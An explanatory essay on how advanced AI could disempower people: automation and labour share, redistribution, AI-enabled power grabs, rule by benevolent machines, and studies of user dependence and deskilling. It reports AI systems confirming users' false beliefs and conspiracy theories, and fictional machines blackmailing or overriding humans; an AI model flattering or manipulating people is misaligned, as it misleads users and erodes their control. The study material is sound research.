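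Evidence so far on how firms replace workers supports Albrecht's caution. In most estimates, firms cannot easily substitute machines for people. Trammell and Patel themselves cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that reached this conclusion for the United States. But the studies end in 2017, and the dispute is about machines far more capable than any that firms could buy then.

Recent labour-market data could reveal the change sooner. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that firms will first stop hiring for entry-level jobs and then lay off increasingly senior staff. A fall in entry-level hiring would fit this prediction, but a recession could also cause one. A stronger sign would be firms producing more for several years while employing fewer people, first at entry level and then at increasingly senior levels.

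People might also keep paying for human work because they enjoy it, a possibility Trammell examines in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Somebody with a warehouse full of cars, clothes and fine food might prefer a concert ticket to more of them. In a simple model, even a mild liking for human performers eventually pushes labour's share of income towards 100%, because machine-made goods become so plentiful that people place little value on having more.

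Trammell still expects labour's share to fall to nearly nothing. Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts. Some people will never run out of uses for machines, such as fighting wars or extending their lives. Going to a concert also means giving up an evening of machine-made entertainment that may be far better. Arts, entertainment and recreation currently make up 1.1% of American output, and wages in the industry make up less than 0.6%. If a few stars earned most of the money, even a high labour share would do little for everyone else.

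These objections give more reason to think the change could be slow than to think it won't happen. A slow change would still help workers. If machines could not do some essential tasks for another 20 years, the people who did those tasks could strike during that period and would have time to win legal protection for everyone.

### Universal income or shared ownership

In the example, the workers could get their 550 in two simple ways. The government could tax the owners' income at 58% and pay the money out as a universal income, a regular payment to everybody. Or the workers could own 58% of the property and receive the same amount as dividends. They could buy the same things either way, but the two arrangements differ in what happens if somebody wants to stop paying them.

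A universal income lasts only as long as governments choose to fund it. Drago and Laine also expect international competition to put pressure on governments to cut the payments, because a country that taxes its AI companies heavily could fall behind one that doesn't. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax the use of AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Acting early makes sense because voters have more influence now, but a future government could still repeal the tax.

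Trammell and Patel prefer to redistribute property, because this would spread power as well as income. Shares can carry votes on how a company is run, and a government that wanted to stop the dividends would have to confiscate the shares, which might alarm every other property owner. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances to subsidise small ones, perhaps with a grant for every baby. Social Europe's *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?* (2025) also recommends spreading ownership, although its main concern is income inequality.

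One danger is that people would sell their shares. In an economy with hardly any wages, someone who spent all their capital might never earn it back. Trammell and Patel say the government might have to limit how quickly people spend what they own. Such a limit would protect people from ruin but give them less control over their property.

Owning shares doesn't guarantee much influence either. Millions of people with a few shares each may struggle to overrule a company's managers. If the state holds the shares on their behalf, as Norway's does, people again depend on the government. Restrepo's suggestion that society could treat computing power as a public resource and share out the returns raises the same problem. A company's promise to share its profits may be weaker still. OpenAI originally capped the profits it could keep and promised to distribute the rest to the world, but Drago and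 Laine pointed out that it was already changing its structure to remove the cap.

Shared ownership therefore protects bargaining power better than a universal income if people hold the shares themselves and can vote with them. Neither arrangement protects people from a government that ignores the courts.

Trammell and Patel think redistribution could be easier after full automation, as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work, and voters may see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. So voters could probably secure a good income by law. It is less clear whether their votes would still count once nobody needed them as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

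### Power without soldiers or officials

The danger discussed so far is that rulers and owners might lose interest in people. Someone can also concentrate power deliberately, such as a president who refuses to leave office, a general, or the head of an AI company.

Anyone who tries to seize power today needs soldiers to occupy buildings, police to arrest opponents, and officials to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, but the units they needed did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

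AI could reduce the number of people who have to agree. Suppose that a plot fails if anyone exposes it, and that each participant independently has a 1% chance of doing so. A plot that needs 500 people stays secret less than 1% of the time:

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

If AI systems can replace all but 20 of them, the chance rises to 82%:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Real people influence each other, so the numbers are only an illustration. They also leave out the leader's ability to choose the 20 most loyal people.

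Better methods of making AI obedient might even help the plotters, since the AI systems only have to follow orders. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats AGI radically concentrating the world economy and breaking democratic institutions as a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome. He also thinks AI could bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

Trammell and Patel give a reason to think ordinary people could keep some power. People can have influence because others need their work, but also because they could do great damage. AI may give more people that ability, for example by making biological weapons easier to engineer. Trammell and Patel hope society could find a safer way to give everyone enough power to demand a say. They compare this to physical fitness, which people used to get from work and now often get from the gym.

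The comparison shows that people can deliberately replace something that work used to provide. But people who want to get fit don't need anyone's permission, whereas citizens who want a share of power may face a ruler who would rather keep it. The ability to cause mass death is also a bad substitute for the ability to strike, because a strike usually needs wide support, while one reckless person might be able to release a virus.

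A better reason for hope is that robots can't yet replace most soldiers and police. While leaders still need people to carry out orders, those people and the voters can insist on rules for the systems that will replace soldiers and police. The rules could require military AI to refuse illegal orders, and require several independent officials to approve any change to its instructions. They would be much harder to win from a government that already had an obedient robot army.

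## A society well run by kind machines

Suppose no president captures the robot army, everyone shares in the income from the machines, and the AI systems that run the firms and ministries act in people's interests. The woman born in 2060 lives happily in this society. Some people think this would be the best thing that ever happened to humanity, while others think she has lost something that comfort can't replace.

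### Hopeful portrayals

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicts that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That would end most diseases, and with luck people could live as long as they wanted. He also hopes that AI will relieve mental illness, lift billions of people out of poverty, and help each citizen get every public service the law entitles them to.

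Amodei expects that AI will eventually become so capable and cheap that the present economy no longer makes sense. One replacement he mentions is an economy in which AI systems hand out resources to people based on what the systems judge worth rewarding. Even if the systems were generous, people's incomes would depend on their judgement. He warns that every such idea has many possible problems. He does not advocate rule by machines; he wants stronger democracies and says he isn't suggesting that AI should literally replace judges.

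Amodei compares his hopes with the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its citizens need neither money nor jobs and live for centuries in good health. Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds where the citizens live. In *The Player of Games*, a citizen named Gurgeh visits a cruel empire that chooses its rulers by an intricate game, and he defeats the emperor. Amodei takes the story to show that fairness and cooperation are a winning strategy. He does not mention that a machine blackmailed Gurgeh into going, or that this machine was secretly working for the Culture. Even the Culture's kind machines manipulate people when they think the cause is good enough.

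In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would live for once technology had solved all their practical problems. Besides losing paid work, people would have little reason to study or exercise if a machine could give them the same knowledge or fitness directly, and parents might wonder whether a machine would bring up their children better. Bostrom still thinks such lives could be very good. People could enjoy pleasure and beauty, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals, as players of a game do.

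Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for research that underlies today's AI, made a different proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He doubts that people can keep much more intelligent systems submissive, so he wants developers to give AI something like a mother's instincts. A mother and her baby are the only example he knows of a more intelligent being letting a less intelligent one control it. He admitted he did not know how to build such an AI.

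### Kindness that leaves nothing to do

In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots called humanoids have a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They cook and build better than anyone. They also stop people from driving or using sharp tools, because somebody might get hurt. When the humanoids' inventor tries to stop them, they operate on his brain, and he becomes content. At the end, the main character sits with his hands folded and insists that he is happy, so that they won't operate on him too.

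The humanoids follow their directive exactly, but the directive is faulty because it leaves out people's freedom. Better designers could tell their machines to respect both freedom and safety. So the story is a good argument against careless instructions, but it doesn't refute Hinton or Amodei.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes how people could become dependent on machines even if the machines forbade nothing. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching so that civilisation could continue. Each generation had to do this because knowledge was of no use unless somebody understood it. If machines can understand it and run everything, people lose the practical incentive to learn, and after a few generations they might be unable to take over again. Russell thinks the remedy would have to be cultural, with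 people coming to admire ability and independence more than ease.

### The value of doing things yourself

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the classic argument that a pleasant life isn't enough. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. A person floating in a tank would believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people would have good reason not to plug in, partly because they want to do certain things, not just feel as if they are doing them.

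The woman born in 2060 has real friends and climbs a real mountain, so Nozick's "result machine" fits her life better than his experience machine. The result machine produces in the world whatever result a person would have produced. If she wants a clean river, she gets one without doing anything to clean it.

Amodei answers that almost nobody is the world's best at anything, and that few people seem to mind. He enjoys trying to cycle up a mountain faster, even though somebody else is much better at it. He thinks people could still spend years on a very difficult project. He adds that hunter-gatherers might have thought a life without hunting was meaningless, and that they would have been wrong about us.

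This answer is good for cycling but weaker for nursing. A nurse may care about her work because her patients recover through her efforts. If an AI system would cure them sooner, she can keep treating them only by making them worse off. She might find other things to live for, and Amodei thinks most meaning comes from human relationships, but she would still have lost a kind of usefulness that no hobby provides.

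How bad comfortable dependence would be depends on what makes a life go well. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) imagine a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings who have no real autonomy and never grow. If knowledge, friendship and achievement matter in themselves, that future has lost almost everything of value. If only conscious experience matters, a future of striving and achievement would waste resources that could have supported more bliss.

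Losing useful work is also different from losing power. A democracy in full control of its machines could let them do all the nursing, and its nurses would have the same complaint. Nozick's argument is therefore a reason to worry about automation in general, but only a limited reason to worry about who is in charge.

### A kind master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in your life at will. A slave with a kind master may never receive an unwelcome order, but he can do as he likes only because the master lets him, and he has a reason to flatter the master. Under the more common definition, people are free if nobody actually interferes with them, so the same slave would be free for as long as his master stayed kind.

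The woman born in 2060 is unfree by Pettit's definition, however well the AI systems treat her. Defenders of her society can reply that people depend on others all the time without tragedy. Children depend on their parents, and a patient under anaesthetic can't overrule the surgeon.

But the surgeon's power is narrow and brief. The patient agreed to it, and if the surgeon abuses it, others can take away her licence. Parents have much wider power over a child, but courts can remove the child from them, and a good parent spends years preparing the child to manage without help. This is a problem for Hinton's comparison, because a mother who kept her son dependent until he was 80 would have failed him, even if she was never unkind.

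Some people, including people with severe disabilities, depend on others for their whole lives, and their lives can be very good, so dependence does not in itself ruin a life. But their carers answer to inspectors, relatives and courts. In a society run completely by machines, no person could hold the machines to account in this way.

It is harder to say whether domination would still be bad if the machines were certain never to abuse their power. Pettit's argument implies that it would, but someone who values freedom mainly as protection against abuse can disagree. Intuitions about slavery are not much help, because every master in history was a fallible human who gained from the slave's work, while an AI system built to serve people might gain nothing from them.

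### Mistakes nobody could correct

A kind machine could be wrong about what is good for people. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the start of farming have lived with grave wrongs such as slavery and the subjugation of women, and that often even the victims did not see these as wrong. If the rulers of 1700 had built kind machines with the moral beliefs of the time, the machines might have fed slaves well but kept them enslaved. Campaigners and rebels helped end slavery, and well-meaning machines able to run a society could have stopped both.

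Ordinary mistakes could last too. 80,000 Hours suggests that officials may not understand the AI systems behind key services well enough to change what those systems do. For example, a health service might aim for long lives and do too little about pain.

Russell's proposal for AI design addresses some of this. He wants machines to be uncertain about what people prefer, to learn from how people behave, and to let people switch them off. Such a machine would treat a complaint as evidence that it had made a mistake. But this works only while people have opinions of their own. If they learned their values from the machine, their answers would mostly repeat its views.

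A superintelligent adviser might also be better than people at noticing moral mistakes. Fin Moorhouse sees no reason in principle why AI couldn't reason about morality as people do. But he says in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the EA Forum that it would be reasonable to worry about systems that merely tell people what they want to hear. Skills are easier to train when there are plenty of agreed correct answers, and people don't agree on what good moral reasoning looks like.

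### Whether the kindness would last

Kindness could end because a later version of the AI had slightly different goals, because a rival system took over, or because somebody with access changed the instructions. Even a small risk becomes large over a long enough time. Suppose the chance that the kindness ends is 1% in each decade. The chance that it lasts 500 years is then

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

and the chance that it lasts 1,000 years is about 37%. An arrangement meant to be permanent would need a risk that kept falling towards zero.

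Advanced AI systems might govern a society well for 500 years. A human king grows old and may leave the throne to a cruel son, but an AI system could copy itself exactly and check every copy. Free societies also fight wars and elect bad leaders, so their record over the same period would not be perfect either.

Machines with a fixed idea of kindness would preserve the mistakes in it. If they had been built in 1700 with the values common then, they would still be looking after slaves instead of freeing them. If designers let the machines' values change so that they can improve, those values can also get worse. People who want both improvement and safety need a way to step in when a change goes wrong.

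### If people could end the arrangement

Most of these arguments are much weaker if people can dismiss the machines whenever they like. The machines would then not be masters in Pettit's sense. Voters could correct a mistake once they noticed it, and they could leave if the machines stopped being kind, provided that leaving did not require the machines' cooperation. The nurse would gain much less, because the right to vote for a different system would not by itself make anyone need her.

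The difficulty is to keep such a right usable. People could have it in law and still have no realistic way to exercise it.

#### Example: a country that wants its surgeons back

A country lets AI systems perform all its surgery. The law allows voters to return the work to people at any time. Forty years later, the last human surgeon has died, and a vote to return the work to people would leave the country without surgery for many years.

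So suppose that parliament had decided at the start to keep 200 human surgeons in practice, each doing 100 operations a year. The AI systems lose one patient in 1,000 and the human surgeons lose one in 100. The extra deaths each year are

200 × 100 × (0.010 − 0.001) = 180

The country could still change its mind, but 180 patients a year would die as a result. Patients for the scheme would have to volunteer or be chosen by lot. In any one year, ending the scheme would seem sensible, since nobody would expect to need it soon. Surgeons could instead practise on simulated patients, or operate with an AI system ready to step in. That would save lives, but nobody would know how well the surgeons could manage without AI.

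#### Choosing dependence after careful thought

People might think all this through and still choose to depend on the machines. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that humanity may one day be happy to hand the future over to AI systems it considers worthy descendants. If everyone made that choice freely and with good information, it would be presumptuous to call the result a catastrophe.

An irrevocable choice would also bind later generations, who had no part in it. It would be hard to know whether the choice was free if AI systems had spent decades advising the people who made it. A revocable arrangement avoids the first problem and eases the second. It would take little from people who prefer dependence, since each generation could choose it again.

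### Dean Ball's rejection of the handover

In a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026, Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, rejected a future in which machines direct companies and governments (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). Ball believes that the AI industry has largely accepted this future. He calls this the "silent consensus" and says that people accept such a future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

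Ball objects to this future even if the machines are benevolent. He compares people in it to passengers in a very nice car who have no control over where it goes. He gives two main reasons why people should keep control. The first is that human beings built civilisation and worked out its morality and law, so it belongs to them. The second is that citizens don't lose their rights because a neighbour has better judgement, and Ball sees no reason why they should lose them to a cleverer machine.

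The historical reason is the weaker one, because a family that built a farm is entitled to keep it but may also sign it over to someone else. The argument about standing explains why machines should not take power without permission, however wise they are, but it does not settle whether people may give power away.

Some critics would say that people have no control to hand over, because they do not control the world today. Ball accepts that no single "we" decides what happens, but human beings collectively are the most powerful actors on Earth, and he thinks this would end. A voter today has almost no influence alone, but all the voters together can remove a government, which the woman born in 2060 and all her neighbours could not do. The critics have a better case for people who already live under a dictator, since a kind machine would probably treat them better and might leave them no less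 powerful.

The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* agrees with Ball that people should stay in charge but finds his defence empty. It argues that he values human activity only for being human and has no account of virtue or of what makes a life good. Species membership is a thin basis for a whole vision of the future. But the claim about citizens' standing does not need a theory of virtue, because people have rights whether or not they are virtuous.

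Moorhouse describes a wider disagreement about what would make a future great. Some people think its values must be recognisably human, which he calls a "humanity forever" view. Others think it must be radically different from humanity today, perhaps with different kinds of beings in charge. Both groups want to prevent obvious disasters from AI, but they could disagree profoundly about what should happen after that.

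Ball thinks believers in the silent consensus have overestimated how quickly AI will displace people. If they had heard about today's systems five or ten years ago, he says, they would probably have predicted much more unemployment than there is. This is a fair point about speed, but a slow handover could still eventually be complete. Ball admits he might be wrong. If autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones, he says, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

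According to The Harvard Salient, the measures he discussed included limiting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. He preferred agreements and incentives to bans, which could drive development underground. The article objects that such restrictions would create a monopoly. This objection is serious because restrictions strong enough to keep machines from ruling could give a small group of people lasting control over everyone else.

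### A good future that misses most of its value

A society can avoid every disaster and still achieve much less than it might have. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes two ways to improve the long-run future. "Surviving" means avoiding catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and "flourishing" means making the future better if people do avoid them.

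He illustrates the difference with numbers close to his own views. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a surviving civilisation would achieve only 10% of the value of the best future it could realistically reach. The expected value of the future is then

0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08

or 8% of the best. If somebody removed all the risk of catastrophe, it would rise to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. If somebody instead made every surviving future as good as possible, it would rise to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would achieve as much as removing the entire risk of catastrophe.

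The 10% may seem absurdly low. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend a figure of this kind by describing a "common-sense utopia" with no war, hardly any animal suffering, and a hundred billion wonderfully happy people who can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They then list ways even this society might lose most of its possible value. It might treat conscious digital beings as property, or ban the best things in life because they seem unnatural. It might also be far too small, if a galaxy full of flourishing lives would be billions of times better than a single solar system.

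They suggest thinking of the value of the future as many factors multiplied together. A made-up case shows the effect. A society that scored 80% on each of ten factors would achieve

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11% of what was possible, even though it did well on everything.

These comparisons depend heavily on the starting estimates, and Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) considers a range of them. If survival has a 65% chance and surviving futures reach half of their potential, the problem of flourishing is only 1.9 times as large as the problem of surviving. If survival has a 99% chance and surviving futures reach 1% of their potential, it is 9,801 times as large.

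MacAskill thinks the best argument against his own position is that flourishing may be much harder to improve than survival. Many people could agree on how to make a pandemic less deadly, but it is much harder to say how anyone today could improve the values of a civilisation centuries from now. He therefore claims only that work on flourishing and work on survival are in the same "ballpark" of priority.

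A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* objects to treating the best future as a small island that humanity must steer towards. The reader thinks of society as a ship already moving through better and worse waters, and would rather improve the ship, since it will probably miss the island anyway. MacAskill's practical advice is fairly similar. He recommends aiming for "viatopia" rather than choosing an ideal society now. Viatopia is a society with very little existential risk, in which many moral views can flourish, many futures remain possible, and people make major decisions thoughtfully.

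Comfortable dependence could fail that test, however happy people were, because it might close off other futures. Its place in MacAskill's scheme is less clear. He lists permanent disempowerment among the catastrophes, but Forethought counts a future as a failure to survive only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. By that standard, a dependent society worth even 1% of the best possible future would have survived without flourishing.

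Moorhouse warns that describing good futures as tiny fractions of the best possible value can make them sound barren. A future with a hundred-thousandth of that value could still be far better than the present world, and all the joy in it would be real.

### How bad dependence must be to equal extinction

Ruth and Marek disagreed about which danger was greater because they put different values on a dependent future. It is possible to work out the value at which the answer changes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of extinction is 5% and the chance of permanent comfortable dependence is 40%. Extinction loses all the value of a free future, and dependence loses one eighth of it. The average losses are then equal:

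extinction: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

dependence: 0.40 × ⅛ = 0.05

The break-even fraction is the chance of extinction divided by the chance of dependence, which is an eighth on these numbers. Dependence is the greater danger if it would lose more than that fraction of the value.

| Share of value lost in a dependent future | Average loss from a 40% chance of it | Compared with a 5% chance of extinction |
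|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | extinction is 12.5 times worse |
| 5% | 2% | extinction is 2.5 times worse |
| 12.5% (one eighth) | 5% | equal |
| 50% | 20% | dependence is 4 times worse |
| 90% | 36% | dependence is 7.2 times worse |

If people regained control in half of the cases, without much harm in the meantime, the chance of permanent dependence would fall to 20%. Permanent dependence would then have to lose a quarter of the value to match the expected loss from extinction.

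Moorhouse and MacAskill define fractions of value, such as an eighth, by comparing a guaranteed future with a gamble between a better future and near-term extinction. On their definition, dependence loses an eighth of a free society's value if living in the dependent society for certain is as good as a gamble with a seven in eight chance of a free society and a one in eight chance that everyone soon dies.

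Many people would refuse that gamble without hesitation. If they refuse because of how they value the two futures, they think dependence loses less than an eighth of the future's value, and on the invented numbers they should worry more about extinction. But they may refuse because they don't want their children to die, which is a good reason but a separate one from the value of the long-run future. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think intuition is a poor guide here. They admit that it isn't intuitive to prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future, with a 40% chance of extinction, to many futures that seem truly wonderful, but they conclude that this preference is probably right.

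The calculation so far has assumed that a free society would be better than one run by kind machines. MacAskill's low expectations for surviving civilisations give a reason to question this. Suppose that free people would achieve 10% of the best possible value, and that wise machines would achieve 20%. A 40% chance of dependence would then add value on average:

0.40 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.04

The expected loss from a 5% chance of extinction would be only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. Someone who believed these figures would welcome the handover. But nobody could be sure in advance that the machines would do better, and if they did worse, people who had permanently given up control could not take it back.

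## What studies of today's users show about dependence

People already ask AI systems what to say to a partner, how to solve a maths problem and where a tumour might be growing. By late 2025, ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users. Researchers have begun to study whether people hand decisions to AI and later regret doing so, and whether they can still do the work once the AI is taken away.

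### What people ask Claude to decide

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude on Anthropic's consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone less able to run their own life:

- Distorted beliefs: the AI could give the person a false picture of the world. The researchers' example of a severe case is a user who claims to predict the price of Bitcoin from the phases of the moon and wants to invest his life savings. The AI tells him he may have a genuine edge.
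- Distorted value judgements: the person lets the AI decide what is right or wrong. Some users repeatedly asked whether a partner was manipulative or abusive and accepted the verdict.
- Distorted actions: the AI takes over choices that ought to express the person's own values. Some users asked for romantic messages word for word, including how many hours to wait before sending them, and then came back for the next one.

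Asking for advice doesn't count by itself. If Claude helps a user work out what she wants, the conversation scores "none".

AI models did the reading. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. It also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely. Anthropic published a summary with these rates for severe cases:

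| What Opus rated as severe | How often |
|---|---|
| Potential for distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Potential for distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential for distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| The user is in a crisis or otherwise very vulnerable | 1 in 300 |
| The user is strongly attached to the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| The user cannot get through the day without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
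| The user treats the AI as an absolute authority | 1 in 3,900 |

Mild cases of each distortion were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

The problem was most common in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with about 5% of those about health and less than 1% of those about software. Users usually started it by asking "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and they seldom objected to the answer. Anthropic describes this as people voluntarily giving up their own judgement while Claude goes along with it.

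### Potential is not harm

These rates count conversations that could have misled somebody, whether or not they did. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls which treatments a patient can get and much of what she knows about her illness, so every appointment could disempower her, but most doctors don't abuse that control. Similarly, a user may ignore Claude's opinion of her husband, or the opinion may be correct. Futurism, a technology news site, missed this distinction when it reported that one in 1,300 conversations "led to reality distortion".

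The researchers also looked for signs that the conversations had affected users. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Some of them ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed. In about 1 in 5,600, users seemed to have done something that went against their values. Typically they had sent a relative or former partner a message written by Claude, and then told Claude things like "it wasn't me". The true numbers could be higher, because someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to tell Claude.

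Rare events are also hard to count accurately. To check the ratings, a person rated 50 conversations, and Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is accurate enough to show that conversations about relationships are riskier than conversations about software, but not to establish a rate of 1 in 1,300, which amounts to about 1,150 conversations, or 1% of those that Opus rated. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of them as severe, mistakes could account for the whole figure, and a check on 50 conversations cannot rule out an error rate that low. The rate could also be too low, because in a separate test the first filter threw out about 12% of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe on some measure. Sharma and colleagues say that nobody should treat their rates as precise.

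#### From conversations to people

Even a low rate can affect many people. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot on a given day and each has one conversation. If the rate for Claude held for all of them, then

100,000,000 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 77,000

people a day would have a conversation with severe potential to distort their beliefs.

How many people that makes over a year depends on whether they are the same people each day. If such conversations happen at random, the chance that a daily user has at least one within a year is

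1 − (1 − 1/1,300)³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.24

or about a quarter of all users. If the same 77,000 people have one every day, it is less than a tenth of 1%. The first would mean that a great many people occasionally get bad advice, and the second that a small group is in serious trouble. The study cannot say which is closer to the truth because it looked at each conversation separately and did not follow users over time. Its descriptions of people who return for every next instruction suggest that at least some of the problem is concentrated.

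### Ratings, regret and the trend

Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. Those in which users seemed to have acted against their own values got one less often than average. Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favorably, presumably because they hadn't given up those beliefs.

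Developers train models partly on people's ratings, so training could produce more of the misleading answers that people like. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training. They used 360 prompts designed to tempt an AI into taking over a user's judgement, and found that choosing the highest-scoring answers did not much change how often the answers were disempowering. Ordinary training may not be making the problem worse, but it can't be relied on to solve it.

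The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or, as the models made fewer simple mistakes, people may have complained less about those, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the total. The rise is a reason to keep measuring, but it doesn't show that people are becoming more dependent.

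Anthropic was studying its own product, with its own models as judges, and has an obvious interest in finding low rates. Outsiders cannot check the conversations. But the company published results that do not flatter it, and the researchers released their rating instructions so that others can test other chatbots. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, are based outside Anthropic and also helped write the gradual disempowerment paper, so they had no obvious reason to play down the danger. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted *Who's in Charge?* in 2026. The study still needs to be repeated by researchers who do not work with Anthropic, using another company's chatbot.

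### Doctors working without the AI

Someone who regrets sending a message Claude wrote can write the next one herself, but it would be harder to recover if she had forgotten how. The best-known evidence that this happens to professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Skill is usually measured by the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

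Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 unassisted examinations from the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

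*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the main objections. The patients in the two periods differed, and nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly, which is odd if the doctors had lost skill.

The fall in the detection rate remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The number of adenomas found per examination also fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, although this drop could be due to chance. But the number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it isn't clear whether the later patients were assigned to examinations without AI at random. If they weren't, those patients might have had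 fewer adenomas to find.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since tested the same worry in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

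| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had fallen into a habit but had not lost the skill. However, the trial doesn't rule out a real loss, since its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

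A little evidence suggests that AI can help doctors learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better results from doctors who had trained with AI and then worked independently, but it included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on deskilling, the Polish one.

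Patients could be better off with AI even if the Polish result is correct. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Some studies of everyday practice have found no such benefit. But if the benefit is real, doctors' weaker skills matter only when the AI isn't working.

### Students and programmers

The Polish and Norwegian doctors had begun to learn their skill before they had AI, but students may never learn theirs. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, others used a version that gave hints and was designed not to give the answer, and the rest had no AI.

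During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the hints scored 127% higher. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI. Students who had used the hints did about as well as those who had practiced without AI, so the hints prevented the harm but did not lead to extra learning, despite the higher practice scores.

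Adults can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. The group with AI was not significantly faster at the tasks either. Programmers who asked the AI to explain things tended to score higher than those who only let it write the code.

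*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result for logic puzzles. People asked for help from a simulated AI more often when it cost less, and those who had asked did worse than those who hadn't once the help was gone. This comparison is weaker than the other two because people who are bad at puzzles may be more likely to ask for help.

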